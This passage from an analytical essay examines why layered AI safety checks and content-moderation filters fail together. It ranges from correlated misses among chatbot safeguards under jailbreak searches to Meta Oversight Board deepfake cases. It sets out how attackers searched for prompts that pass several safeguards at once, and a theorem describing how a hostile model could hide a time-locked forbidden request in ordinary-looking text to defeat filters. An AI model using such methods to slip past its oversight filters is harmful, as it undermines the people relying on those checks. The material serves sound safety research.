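The formula with φ applies only to the second question. A request might get past one safeguard in one wording and a second safeguard in another, though each safeguard would have stopped the wording that got past the other. Conversely, tests on prompts aimed at one safeguard do not show what an attacker could achieve by searching for a way past all of them.

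For the first question, φ was between 0.49 and 0.65 for every pair that did not include the classifier. The researchers also ran the search several times against the chatbot with no safeguard, and those runs agreed with each other at an average φ of 0.62. This agreement arises largely because the chatbot answers some harmful requests more readily than others, which would make any two safeguards appear to fail together even if they shared no weaknesses.

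Two safeguards had a φ of 1.00 on 800 shared prompts because neither blocked any of them. That value would normally mean that they had exactly the same blind spots, but each also had a φ of 1.00 when compared with using no safeguard, so here it showed only that neither had any effect.

For the third question, the researchers attacked the safeguards both separately and together, then compared the success rate against the assembled safeguards with the rate implied by the separate results. With the classifier left out, the separate results implied that 47% of attacks would get past the other six, but 57% did. Against the best of the six alone, 65% succeeded. Four pairs they tested did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair. A second safeguard can therefore add almost no protection against an attacker who searches for prompts that pass both.

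The classifier was much stronger, but its miss rate also depended on the attack. It let through 3% of attempts by one search method and 19% by another that used far fewer tries. Multiplying miss rates from different kinds of attack would therefore not give the combined miss rate for either one.

When filters overlap, they catch less harm together, but they also stop less harmless material. If two filters each stop 3% of harmless videos and always stop the same ones, together they stop 3%. If their false alarms are independent, they stop 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%. A check that works differently from the others may catch more harm, but its false alarms also fall on different harmless material.

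The chatbot's seven safeguards wrongly refused many of the same harmless prompts. When each was tested separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts, whereas independent refusals would have affected 81. But when all seven were combined, the system refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse.

Those extra refusals came from interactions between safeguards. One safeguard adds instructions that encourage the chatbot to refuse, and another gives the chatbot altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote among its answers. Both change what the chatbot does before other safeguards examine it, so testing each safeguard alone could not reveal their combined effect. This is an example, involving false alarms, of how systems can fail through interactions between components that pass their own tests.

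These experiments used small, older chatbots, and a human reader often disagreed with the automatic grader about which answers were harmful, so the exact percentages may not apply to current products. The gap between 60 and 83 is more reliable, because both figures come from the same 100 prompts and the gap was identical in all three repetitions.

### Programs written separately

Engineers hoped long ago that programmers working separately would make independent mistakes. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will rarely be wrong.

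The best-known test is reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and ran every program on the same million test cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six never failed.

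But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight of the 27 programs failed at once. One shared mistake was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle between such points can be either 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot about 180°.

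Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that critics had described the work inaccurately. The two researchers claimed only that the method may be less reliable than calculations based on independence predict, not that it never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the same specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that qualified for the main test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many programs failed on exactly the same cases even though different companies' agents had written them in different languages. The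 most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, much of this gain probably came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, over half of all the failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two members made the same mistake and outvoted the third.

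Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) give a broader estimate in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, based on 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among three or five programs achieved about 43–44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs in a group, the figure was below 30%.

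A vote of three models fails when two are wrong, while a row of filters fails only when a harmful video gets past every one. Both rely on the models making mistakes on different inputs, and in both cases using different companies' models has helped less than one might hope.

### Shared mechanism or hard cases

Checks may miss the same things for two main reasons. They may have the same blind spot, for example because they were trained on similar data, or some cases may be hard for any check. Both filters may have missed the cartoon in which one bear beats another with a hammer because they had learned that soft colours and round faces are harmless, or because the blow is on screen for only a fifth of a second. A filter trained on different examples would help with the first problem but probably not the second.

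Hard cases alone can produce a large overlap. Suppose 90% of harmful videos are easy, and each of two checks misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses 55% of those. Each check then misses 10% overall. Suppose also that within each group the checks miss independently. The joint miss rate is

$$0.9\times 0.05^2 + 0.1\times 0.55^2 = 0.0325$$

or 3.25%, over three times the 1% that multiplying the overall rates would give. In general, let *d* be the chance that a check misses a particular case. If two checks find the same cases equally hard, both miss that case with probability *d*², and the average of *d*² over all cases is

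$$p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(d)$$

Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make independently written programs fail together. The chance that two such programs both fail exceeds the product of their separate failure rates by the variance in difficulty. Knight and Leveson's students gave this explanation some support when they named surprisingly similar parts of the task as the hardest.

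If different cases are hard for each check, the covariance between their difficulties replaces the variance, and it can be zero or negative. This would explain the results with the rule list. A harmful command in unfamiliar wording is hard for a list of patterns to catch, but may be easy for a judge that interprets the command's meaning.

Some of the evidence for a shared mechanism comes from the wrong answers models give. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A question's difficulty can explain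 why two models both get it wrong, but less easily why they choose the same wrong answer. This agreement is not decisive evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because almost anyone might find one wrong answer more tempting than the others.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found that judges made overlapping errors and that the difficulty of the items explained little of the overlap. Nine judges from seven model families did tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation (φ) between the judges' errors was 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with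 the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Only 6.8% of that shortfall came from difficulty, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the questions into finer groups. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a question. A question can be easy for people and hard for every current model, and this measure would then count the models' shared errors as unexplained by difficulty.

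Other measures of difficulty give very different results. In the experiments with the small chatbot, differences in how readily it answered each request without any safeguard explained 71% of the association between safeguards. A statistical model of the same data gave 83%. For a second chatbot that refused more often, the first method gave only 34%. For the judges of agents' actions, the share ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending partly on which other checks the researcher used to decide that an action was hard.

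This last range shows why current data cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers measure how hard a case is by counting how many other checks miss it. If those checks are similar models, they may share the blind spot too, and the measure then counts a shared mechanism as difficulty. Very different checks, like the rule list, are a poor guide to what is hard for a judge, so using them leaves some of the effect of real difficulty unexplained. The unexplained part of the overlap is therefore not a measurement of shared mechanism.

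*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* directly tested one possible reason that stacked checks might miss the same things, which is that disguised commands, such as encoded ones, are especially likely to get past two judges at once. It found no evidence of this. If anything, disguised commands were less likely to get past both judges, but so few did that the test could only have detected a large effect.

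A better experiment would change only what the checks share. Researchers could train some pairs of filters on the same examples and other pairs on different examples, then run them all on the same harmful videos. If the pairs trained on different examples shared fewer misses at similar individual miss rates, sharing training examples would be part of the cause. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* proposes making a chatbot itself more resistant, leaving the safeguards around it unchanged, and checking whether the correlation between those safeguards falls.

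### How much a second check is worth

A developer can benefit from a second check without knowing how much its misses overlap with the first's. A harmful case gets past two filters only if both miss it, so on a fixed set of cases the joint miss rate cannot be higher than the better filter's. Of the 59 harmful actions that Opus missed, Haiku caught 30. An independent judge with Haiku's miss rate would have caught about 53, but adding Haiku still cut the number that got through by about half. The rule list caught 52 of the 59.

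The argument for layered checks therefore still holds, in a weaker form. A second check usually helps against harm that nobody has designed to get past it, though less than multiplying the checks' miss rates would suggest. It tends to help more if it works differently from the first. Dung and Mai draw a similar conclusion for AI safety research. They would often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from existing techniques over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

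A poor check can be as useful as a good one if its misses overlap less with those of the existing check. Suppose the platform's classifier misses 10% of harmful children's videos. Adding a second classifier that also misses 10%, with the φ of 0.43 found for Haiku and Opus, would lower the joint miss rate to about 4.9%. Adding a list of banned words that misses half of the harmful videos, independently of the classifier, would lower it to 5%.

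The word list would reach that figure only if its catches were spread evenly over the videos the classifier misses. If most of those videos are silent scenes like the one with the bears, the list will catch almost none of them, because it searches the transcript.

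## Whether automated moderation can judge combined meaning

The window-cleaner scene would get past both a word list and a classifier that receives only the frames, so the final-filter argument requires at least one check that evaluates words and pictures together. That check would have to miss very few harmful videos, and it could not block so many harmless ones that the platform turns it off.

### How the software reaches a decision

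Platforms differ in the details, but most use some mixture of the same methods, and the cheapest usually come first.

The software computes a short fingerprint of each new upload, called a hash, and looks for it in a list of hashes from files that reviewers have already banned. Some hashes change very little when someone crops or compresses a picture, so altered copies still match. Matching is fast, but it can't recognise new material, such as the videos from a channel that generates 50 a day. A hash also carries no information about context, so a documentary that includes a few seconds of a banned propaganda film may match the film.

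Classifiers then score the upload. An image classifier might take one frame and return 0.03 for nudity and 0.81 for violence, while a text classifier scores the title or transcript. If each classifier receives only one item, neither has information about how the items relate, such as which line plays over which picture. Developers can build classifiers that take several inputs at once, but these still lack any context they aren't given, such as the previous video in a series.

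The platform sets thresholds that determine what happens to a video at each score. It might remove anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.6 and 0.95 to a person, and leave the rest up. Moving a threshold trades misses against false alarms without adding any information about the video.

Some platforms also send the post and a written policy to a general-purpose model, which returns a verdict with reasons. This is the most promising method for judging combined meaning, because the platform can send the script, the frames and the policy in one request. But the model has no information about who will watch the video or why somebody made it, and running a large model on every upload is expensive.

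Finally, some items go to human reviewers, who can judge irony, local slang and intent better than most software, at least if they know the language and have time. However, they mostly receive items that a classifier or a viewer has already flagged. If every classifier gives the window-cleaner scene a low score and no viewer reports it, no reviewer will watch it.

Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, write in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible item unless the law requires human review. They say people have moved from deciding cases to sampling the software's decisions and measuring their quality.

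### What a different threshold can fix

A check may miss harm because its threshold is too high or because its scores don't separate harmful items from harmless ones. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) provide evidence of both in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*. They ran three moderation tools on 1,500 AI-generated images that people had labelled, and counted an image as flagged if its score passed 0.5. The table gives the share of harmful images that each tool flagged.

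| Type of harm | OpenAI | Amazon Rekognition | Google ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and gore | 68.6% | 63.4% | 37.2% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% | 70.7% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% | 64.9% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% | 6.8% | 56.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 8.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |

ShieldGemma's 56.0% for hate speech is less impressive than it looks, because only 22.4% of the images it flagged were hateful.

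The researchers also measured how often a tool gave a randomly chosen harmful image a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%. For self-harm, OpenAI's tool achieved 95% but flagged only 14.9% of the harmful images because its threshold was too high. A lower threshold would catch far more. For stereotypes, all three tools achieved between 46% and 49%, which is no better than guessing, so changing the threshold would not help.

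Part of this failure arises because OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma have no specific category for hate speech or stereotypes, so the researchers used the highest score from any category. The stereotype labels are also less certain, because the eight people who labelled the images agreed much less about stereotypes than about violence, and all of them had a Greek cultural background. Even so, the pattern suggests that a filter may struggle to judge meaning, since recognising a stereotype, unlike a visible wound, requires knowing what people have said about the group it depicts.

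### Sets of harmless pictures

Lv and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the harm appears only when pictures are combined. For most of the harmful sets, a language model described a harmful scene and divided it into visual clues, and an image generator drew each clue as a separate picture. Models and human annotators checked that each picture was harmless alone and that the set was harmful. The test used 574 sets.

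| Check | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba moderation service | 10% | 95% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 16% | 97% |
| Baidu moderation service | 22% | 97% |
| Tencent moderation service | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 67% |
| MiShield-8B | 92% | 90% |

The four commercial services take one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single picture. Joining the images explains some of the poor results. When GPT-5.4 received joined pictures, it caught 59% instead of 76%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 94% to 64%. But 59% is still about twice what the best of the four services caught with the same format.

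Lv and colleagues trained a small model, MiShield-8B, for this task. Before the training, it caught 45% of the harmful sets. They taught it to name the important objects in each picture, then state how those objects are connected, and only then give a verdict. Their work supports the case for a final filter, since it suggests that a small model can learn to judge combined meaning.

It may not do as well on a real platform, because its training and test sets came from the same production process, and their mostly generated pictures may be tidier than what people post. The scores of the three large models may also be too high, because the researchers used them to help label the data and accepted an automatic label only when all three agreed.

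Some errors are hard to blame on the models. One harmless set showed tickets or collectibles, cash changing hands and handwritten records. GPT-5.4 labelled it an illegal sale, but the correct label was a hobbyists' exchange. MiShield-8B made the opposite mistake when it labelled pills and a digital scale as the packaging of sweets. A person might need to know who posted the pictures to be sure in either case, and the pictures don't show that.

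### A million posts

Half of the sets in this test were harmful, which is nothing like a platform. Suppose that a platform receives a million posts made of several images, and 1,000 of them are harmful in combination. With MiShield-8B's rates, the filter would catch

$$0.9199 \times 1{,}000 \approx 920$$

harmful posts and wrongly stop

$$(1 - 0.9024) \times 999{,}000 \approx 97{,}500$$

harmless ones. Only one stopped post in 107 would be harmful. If people reviewed all of them at 30 seconds each, they would need about 820 hours, and 80 harmful posts would still have gone live.

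Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 940 harmful posts. It passed 67.25% of the harmless sets, so a platform that blocked everything the model didn't pass would wrongly stop about 327,000 posts. That figure probably overstates how often it called harmless sets unsafe. The model called 270 harmful sets unsafe, and 85.17% of its "unsafe" verdicts were correct, so it gave 317 such verdicts, 47 of them to harmless sets. But 94 harmless sets failed to pass, so the other 47 apparently received no valid verdict. If the platform let posts without a verdict through, it would wrongly stop about 164,000.

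If the platform accepted one false alarm for every harmful post caught, a filter with MiShield-8B's catch rate could wrongly stop only about 0.09% of harmless posts. MiShield-8B stops 9.76%. A test with 287 harmless sets is too small to confirm that a filter meets the 0.09% limit, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

Requiring two checks to agree would reduce false alarms. If MiShield-8B and GPT-5.4 erred independently, they would jointly flag about 6,100 harmless posts and 696 harmful ones. Roughly one flagged post in ten would be harmful, and people could review the flagged posts much more easily, but the platform would miss 304 harmful posts instead of 80. There would probably also be more false alarms than this estimate, because checks often err on the same items.

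The rate of one in 1,000 is invented, and ordinary posts may cause fewer false alarms than the test did. Lv and colleagues chose the harmless sets partly to find out whether models would imagine a harmful story where there was none, whereas most holiday photographs, for example, don't suggest one.

A high rate of false alarms also matters less on some platforms than on others. A children's app with 5,000 videos could lose a tenth of the harmless ones and still have plenty for children to watch. The people who made the lost videos would mind, but the app could choose MiShield-8B's settings and have a person watch the remaining videos. A platform that accepts uploads from everyone can't do this as easily.

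### Whether the text or the picture decides

A filter can receive both a picture and words and still base its decision almost entirely on one of them. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in image editors, which take a picture and a written instruction. They paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three asked the editor to reduce harm, for instance by blurring sensitive details, and three asked it to increase harm. Because the instructions were identical, any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures themselves.

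The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini allowed the edit.

| Instruction | Google, safe picture | Google, unsafe picture | OpenAI, safe picture | OpenAI, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 89.4% | 75.8% | 93.2% | 77.6% |
| Reduce harm | 88.8% | 79.8% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Increase harm | 13.1% | 12.7% | 18.5% | 18.3% |

Overall, Google's editor refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's refused 81.6%. For neutral edits to unsafe pictures, the rates were only 24.2% for Google's and 22.4% for OpenAI's. The picture had almost no effect on the refusal rate when the instruction was harmful.

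The editors rarely refused neutral instructions, but these were not all clearly mistakes, since it isn't obvious that an editor should refuse to brighten a violent photograph. The row for reducing harm is easier to judge. Both editors refused about a fifth of requests to make an unsafe picture safer, which suggests that they reacted to the picture and the instruction separately rather than to what the edit would do.

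Sexual content was the exception. OpenAI's editor allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest the difference arises because developers have had many years to improve nudity classifiers. If so, developers could also improve the weak response to other kinds of unsafe pictures.

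Ordinary pictures also caused fewer false alarms. The safe pictures in the main test came from the same categories as the unsafe ones, so some could still have violent themes. Google's editor blocked 14.0% of harmless requests in the main test but only 3.6% of those involving 200 photographs of neutral subjects. For OpenAI's editor, the rate fell from 11.5% to 0.7%. This supports the suspicion that a filter would stop fewer than 97,500 of a million ordinary posts, but even a rate of 0.7% would stop about 7,000.

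The study didn't include harmless pictures that become harmful when combined with harmless words. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models on roughly that kind of request. They described 781 forbidden pictures and turned each description into several types of request, one of which asked a model to merge reference images that looked harmless separately. GPT-5 produced something harmful in 34.8% of those cases, compared with 6.2% when asked for harmful text.

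That comparison makes merging look worse than it is, since the text requests had different targets. A fairer baseline is plain written requests for the same 781 pictures. GPT-5 failed on 26.4% of those, so merging adds about eight percentage points. Gemini 2.5 failed about equally often either way, on 43.5% of merged images and 44.0% of written requests. Both companies have since released newer models, but these results suggest that many of the failures come from pictures in general, and fewer from combination than the first comparison implies.

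### A theorem against filters

The final-filter argument is supposed to hold even if the earlier components are hostile. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are hostile models for which no efficient filter works. The proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

Their main theorem concerns a filter that screens prompts and runs much faster than the model it protects. The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a known number of steps and that adding computers can't speed up. A standard puzzle starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, after each squaring keeping only the remainder from division by *n*, the product of two secret primes.

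With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut:

$$(7-1)(11-1) = 60, \qquad 2^{10} = 1024 \equiv 4 \pmod{60}, \qquad 2^4 = 16$$

With very large primes and a very large *t*, the shortcut still takes little time, but everyone else must do all the squarings.

An attacker can encrypt a forbidden request and use the puzzle's answer as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request look like random digits. A language model picks each word partly at random, so the attacker can replace the model's random numbers with these digits and generate a prompt that reads like any other. The hostile model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't tell the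 prompt from a harmless one.

A second theorem covers filters on a model's output, which are closer to a platform's final filter. In this theorem, the puzzle takes so long to solve that even a filter with more computing time than the model can't solve it. Whether the output is harmful depends on the puzzle's hidden answer. Ball and colleagues define harm by an "oracle", which represents the output's eventual effects in the world.

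Both theorems show only that some models defeat every efficient filter, which is no reason to distrust filters in easier cases. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived, and that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. They still conclude that external filters cannot achieve safety, which is broader than what they prove if it means filters around ordinary models.

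Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. In 2016, for instance, thieves stole more than $60 million from an Ethereum contract through a flaw that had looked purely theoretical. This is a fair reason to doubt any promise that a filter will contain any model placed behind it. They also ask why anyone with a filter as capable as the model would use the untrusted model at all. That question is less relevant to a video platform such as YouTube, which can't replace a stranger's image generator with its own.

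The theorem has little bearing on the window-cleaner video. The video can hurt a four-year-old in this way only if the child grasps its meaning within a minute or so, and an adult who watches it can recognise the danger just as quickly, without a long calculation. The theorem is more relevant to output whose harm appears much later, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients.

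### Error rates on real platforms

According to the European Commission, the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must report twice a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026).

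*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected those reports from eight platforms. The reports give accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right; precision, the share of stopped items that broke the rules; and recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the software caught (100% minus the miss rate). Reported recall for users' posts ranged from 0.15% at YouTube to 98.65% at X, with Facebook at 52%.

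Differences this large probably come more from different definitions than from different software. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92% and a recall of 0.15%. Accuracy can be high despite such low recall when few posts break the rules. If both figures and YouTube's precision of 86.35% describe the same posts, about 1.08% of those posts broke the rules, and software that never removed anything would also have been right about 98.92% of the time.

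TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%. According to Social Media Today, TikTok also said that its automated systems acted on 93.8% of all violating content without human review. These seem to be the same figure. If so, the reported recall is the share of violations found by TikTok that its software handled without human review, so harmful videos that nobody noticed would not lower it.

A real miss rate requires somebody to search through what the platform left up. Agarwal and colleagues show that existing records can at least set a limit. Suppose that a platform removed a million items by all its methods together, and later confirmed 140,000 user reports about items that it had left up. Even if every removal was correct, the platform caught at most

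$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000 + 140{,}000} \approx 87.7\%$$

of the harm. Reports that nobody made could only lower the figure. The numbers are an illustration, and the paper contains no measurements of any platform.

Successful appeals give a similar minimum for false alarms. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures under the EU law, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. That is about 50 million reversals. The 30% rate can't be applied to all decisions, because people mostly appeal when they think they have a case, and platforms sometimes reverse a decision because of new evidence or out of goodwill.

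Missed violations leave fewer records than false alarms, because nobody notifies the people who might have objected. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It found that the large platforms systematically fail to enforce their own rules on hate speech (Davies, 2026). These disputes include only cases that somebody chose to bring.

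None of these figures measures combination harm separately, and some would hide it. A report counts as a miss only if the second reviewer agrees that the post broke a rule. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the software, the second review and the audit often share a rulebook and training. If all three judge the script and the picture separately, they will pass the window-cleaner video, and the platform's reported error rate will not change.

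Language differences also make the figures harder to interpret. The law requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by each of the EU's 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat reported by country instead, and Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. A figure for Belgium mixes Dutch, French and German, and any country's figure can hide poor accuracy in a less common language. If a filter misses 10% of harmful posts in languages that account for 95% of them, and 60% in the other languages, its overall miss rate is only 12.5%.

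Outside researchers can't easily fill the gap. *Trading nuance for scale?*, an analysis of 439 million moderation decisions in the EU's public database, found that platforms made the vast majority automatically and applied them uniformly across Europe. It also notes that the database has no language-specific data, so nobody can use it to check whether a filter that interprets "pour a glass of the blue one" correctly in English also does so in Maltese.

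## How AI-generated videos got past Meta's checks

Platform-wide error rates can't show which check failed on a particular post. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented platform here because its Oversight Board publishes what happened to individual posts. Meta set up the Board in 2020 and must follow its rulings on posts. Meta doesn't have to follow the Board's recommendations about Meta's rules, but it must respond to them within 60 days. The Board works independently, but Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician* notes that it ultimately relies on Meta for money.

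A post on Meta's platforms can go through several checks. Software scans it, and users can report it. Other software ranks the flagged and reported posts, and human reviewers examine those that rank high enough. A user who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board. Once the Board takes a case, specialists at Meta examine the post, and they may be the first people at the company to review it.

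### Reports that nobody reviewed

The fullest record comes from a decision of June 2026 about an eight-second video on Instagram. It reportedly used AI to impersonate a real woman in a sexualised way. The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* gives the sequence:

1. A user posted the video in September 2025. The next day, software that looks for harmful posts likely to spread widely picked it out, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review.
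2. A few days later, two users reported it for pornography. Their reports did not get priority either.
3. One of them appealed to Meta, and again nobody reviewed the post.
4. The same user appealed to the Board and explained that the video impersonated a friend without her consent.
5. Meta's specialists examined the video, found no violation and restricted it to adults.
6. The Board overruled them and ordered Meta to remove it.

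The scan worked, picking out the video within a day. The failure was in the ranking, which determines whether a person looks at a post. The flag, the reports and the appeal each led to a review only if the video ranked high enough, so they were not the three separate chances to catch it that they appear to be.

Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the forbidden posts they examine, but the ranking sends them only 10% of the forbidden posts that users report. Human review then catches 9.5% of those reported posts and misses 90.5%. An appeal would help if it gave a post a new chance of reaching a reviewer, but if the same ranking puts it near the bottom again, the miss rate stays at 90.5%.

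On 15 June 2025, two days into a war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings, with overlaid text presenting it as live footage from Haifa. According to the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the post received more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that AI had made the video. Six users reported the post, but neither Meta nor an outside fact-checker reviewed it. After a user appealed to the Board, Meta decided that the video needed neither removal nor an AI label. In March 2026 the Board ruled that Meta should have added a "High Risk AI" label, which warns that a post could deceive people about an important matter.

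Fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse had already identified a very similar video on TikTok as false and AI-generated. Meta copies fact-checkers' ratings to identical and nearly identical posts, but the Board thinks the matching may have been too narrow to include this one.

Something similar happened with a manipulated protest video that about 100,000 users viewed. Meta's software flagged it as possible misinformation, made it less visible outside the United States and put it in a queue for fact-checking. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reports that nobody checked it because there were too many posts. A classifier that flagged more videos would only have made that queue longer.

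In September 2026 the Board asked Meta to prioritise AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*. That would help people targeted by deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people), but other reported posts would wait longer unless Meta also added reviewers. The Board acts too late to serve as a final filter, since its decisions on the sexualised video and the war video came about nine months after the uploads.

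### Videos that Meta's rules allowed

Even human review might not have removed these videos. When Meta's specialists eventually examined the sexualised video and the war video, they left both up. They may have been reluctant to reverse a decision that the Board had already questioned, so an ordinary reviewer might have decided differently. But the reasons they gave suggest that the videos stayed up more because of the rules than because of careless reviewing.

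Neither of two Meta rules covered the sexualised video. The first bans sharing intimate images without the subject's consent. Its definition of near nudity was broad enough to include the woman's clothing, but it also requires some sign that she had not consented. The second bans degrading sexualised fakes and requires no such sign, but its definition of near nudity is narrower, and Meta said the video didn't meet it. Either rule would have covered the video if it had used the other's broader condition.

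Meta told the Board that the video would have broken the first rule if the woman herself had reported it. But she had closed her account, and a report from her friend didn't count. Meta said it can't reliably verify such reports, and false ones could lead it to remove pictures that consenting adults had shared. The Board answered that AI impersonation is non-consensual by default, so the existing rule already applied.

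The Board also recommended letting users name trusted friends who can report on their behalf. This probably wouldn't have helped here, because the feature would be in a person's account settings. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider accepting reports from anyone who recognises a person who has no account, which fits the case better but makes false reports harder to prevent.

The case of a Labour councillor in Scotland involved more rules. The Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026) describes an album that a Facebook user posted in November 2025. A deepfake showed the councillor saying that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. A second video showed a protest with apparently AI-generated chanting. A real photograph showed and named her and several other women at a protest against the far right, and the caption accused her, without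 evidence, of tax evasion.

The councillor and another person reported the post for bullying and harassment, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both appealed, again without a review, and the other person then took the case to the Oversight Board. The album received more than 5,000 views, according to the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026). The Board's summary doesn't mention an automated scan, so it is unclear whether software missed the post or flagged it and ranked it too low.

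Meta's specialists then considered four rules and found that none required action:

- **Bullying and harassment:** the ban on "unwanted manipulated imagery" doesn't protect adults who are public figures.
- **Hate speech:** the statement concerned the actions of some refugees, not refugees in general.
- **Misinformation:** the video didn't interfere with an election, and no "Trusted Partner" had flagged it as likely to contribute to imminent harm. Trusted Partners are outside organisations that warn Meta about risks.
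- **AI labels:** no election or crisis was under way, few people had reacted to the post, and Meta considered it satire.

On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove the video. A majority found that it accused refugees as a group of serious sexual crimes and was therefore hate speech. A minority thought it attacked the councillor's alleged views instead. The Board agreed with Meta that the bullying rules did not require removal, and a majority said the same of the misinformation rules. The Board therefore ordered the removal because of what the video said about refugees, not because it faked a politician's opinions. A deepfake that gave her an equally false but milder opinion would probably have stayed up, perhaps with a label.

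On the same day, the Board ruled on a video of a young woman who had discussed women's health in a news interview. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) describes how someone altered the interview so that she announces an official health job, exercises, and gives diet advice while eating junk food. The video followed widespread online abuse about her appearance, according to the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026).

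Meta explained only the last stage of this case, when it applied its rules. It found that the post did not insult her appearance, and it said that its ban on unwanted manipulated imagery does not cover invented conduct. The Board ruled that the video broke the bullying and harassment policy. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), citing The Guardian's coverage, reports that the Board also recommended extending the imagery ban to deepfakes that show private individuals saying or doing things they never did.

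Several of Meta's rules work only if a particular person or organisation alerts the company. The woman in a sexualised video usually has to report it, unless the caption or an outside authority shows that she didn't consent. A Trusted Partner has to warn about dangerous misinformation. Even the ordinary "AI Info" label on a video depends on somebody referring the post to Meta's policy team or on the user disclosing that it was made with AI, which a user who wants to deceive people has no reason to do.

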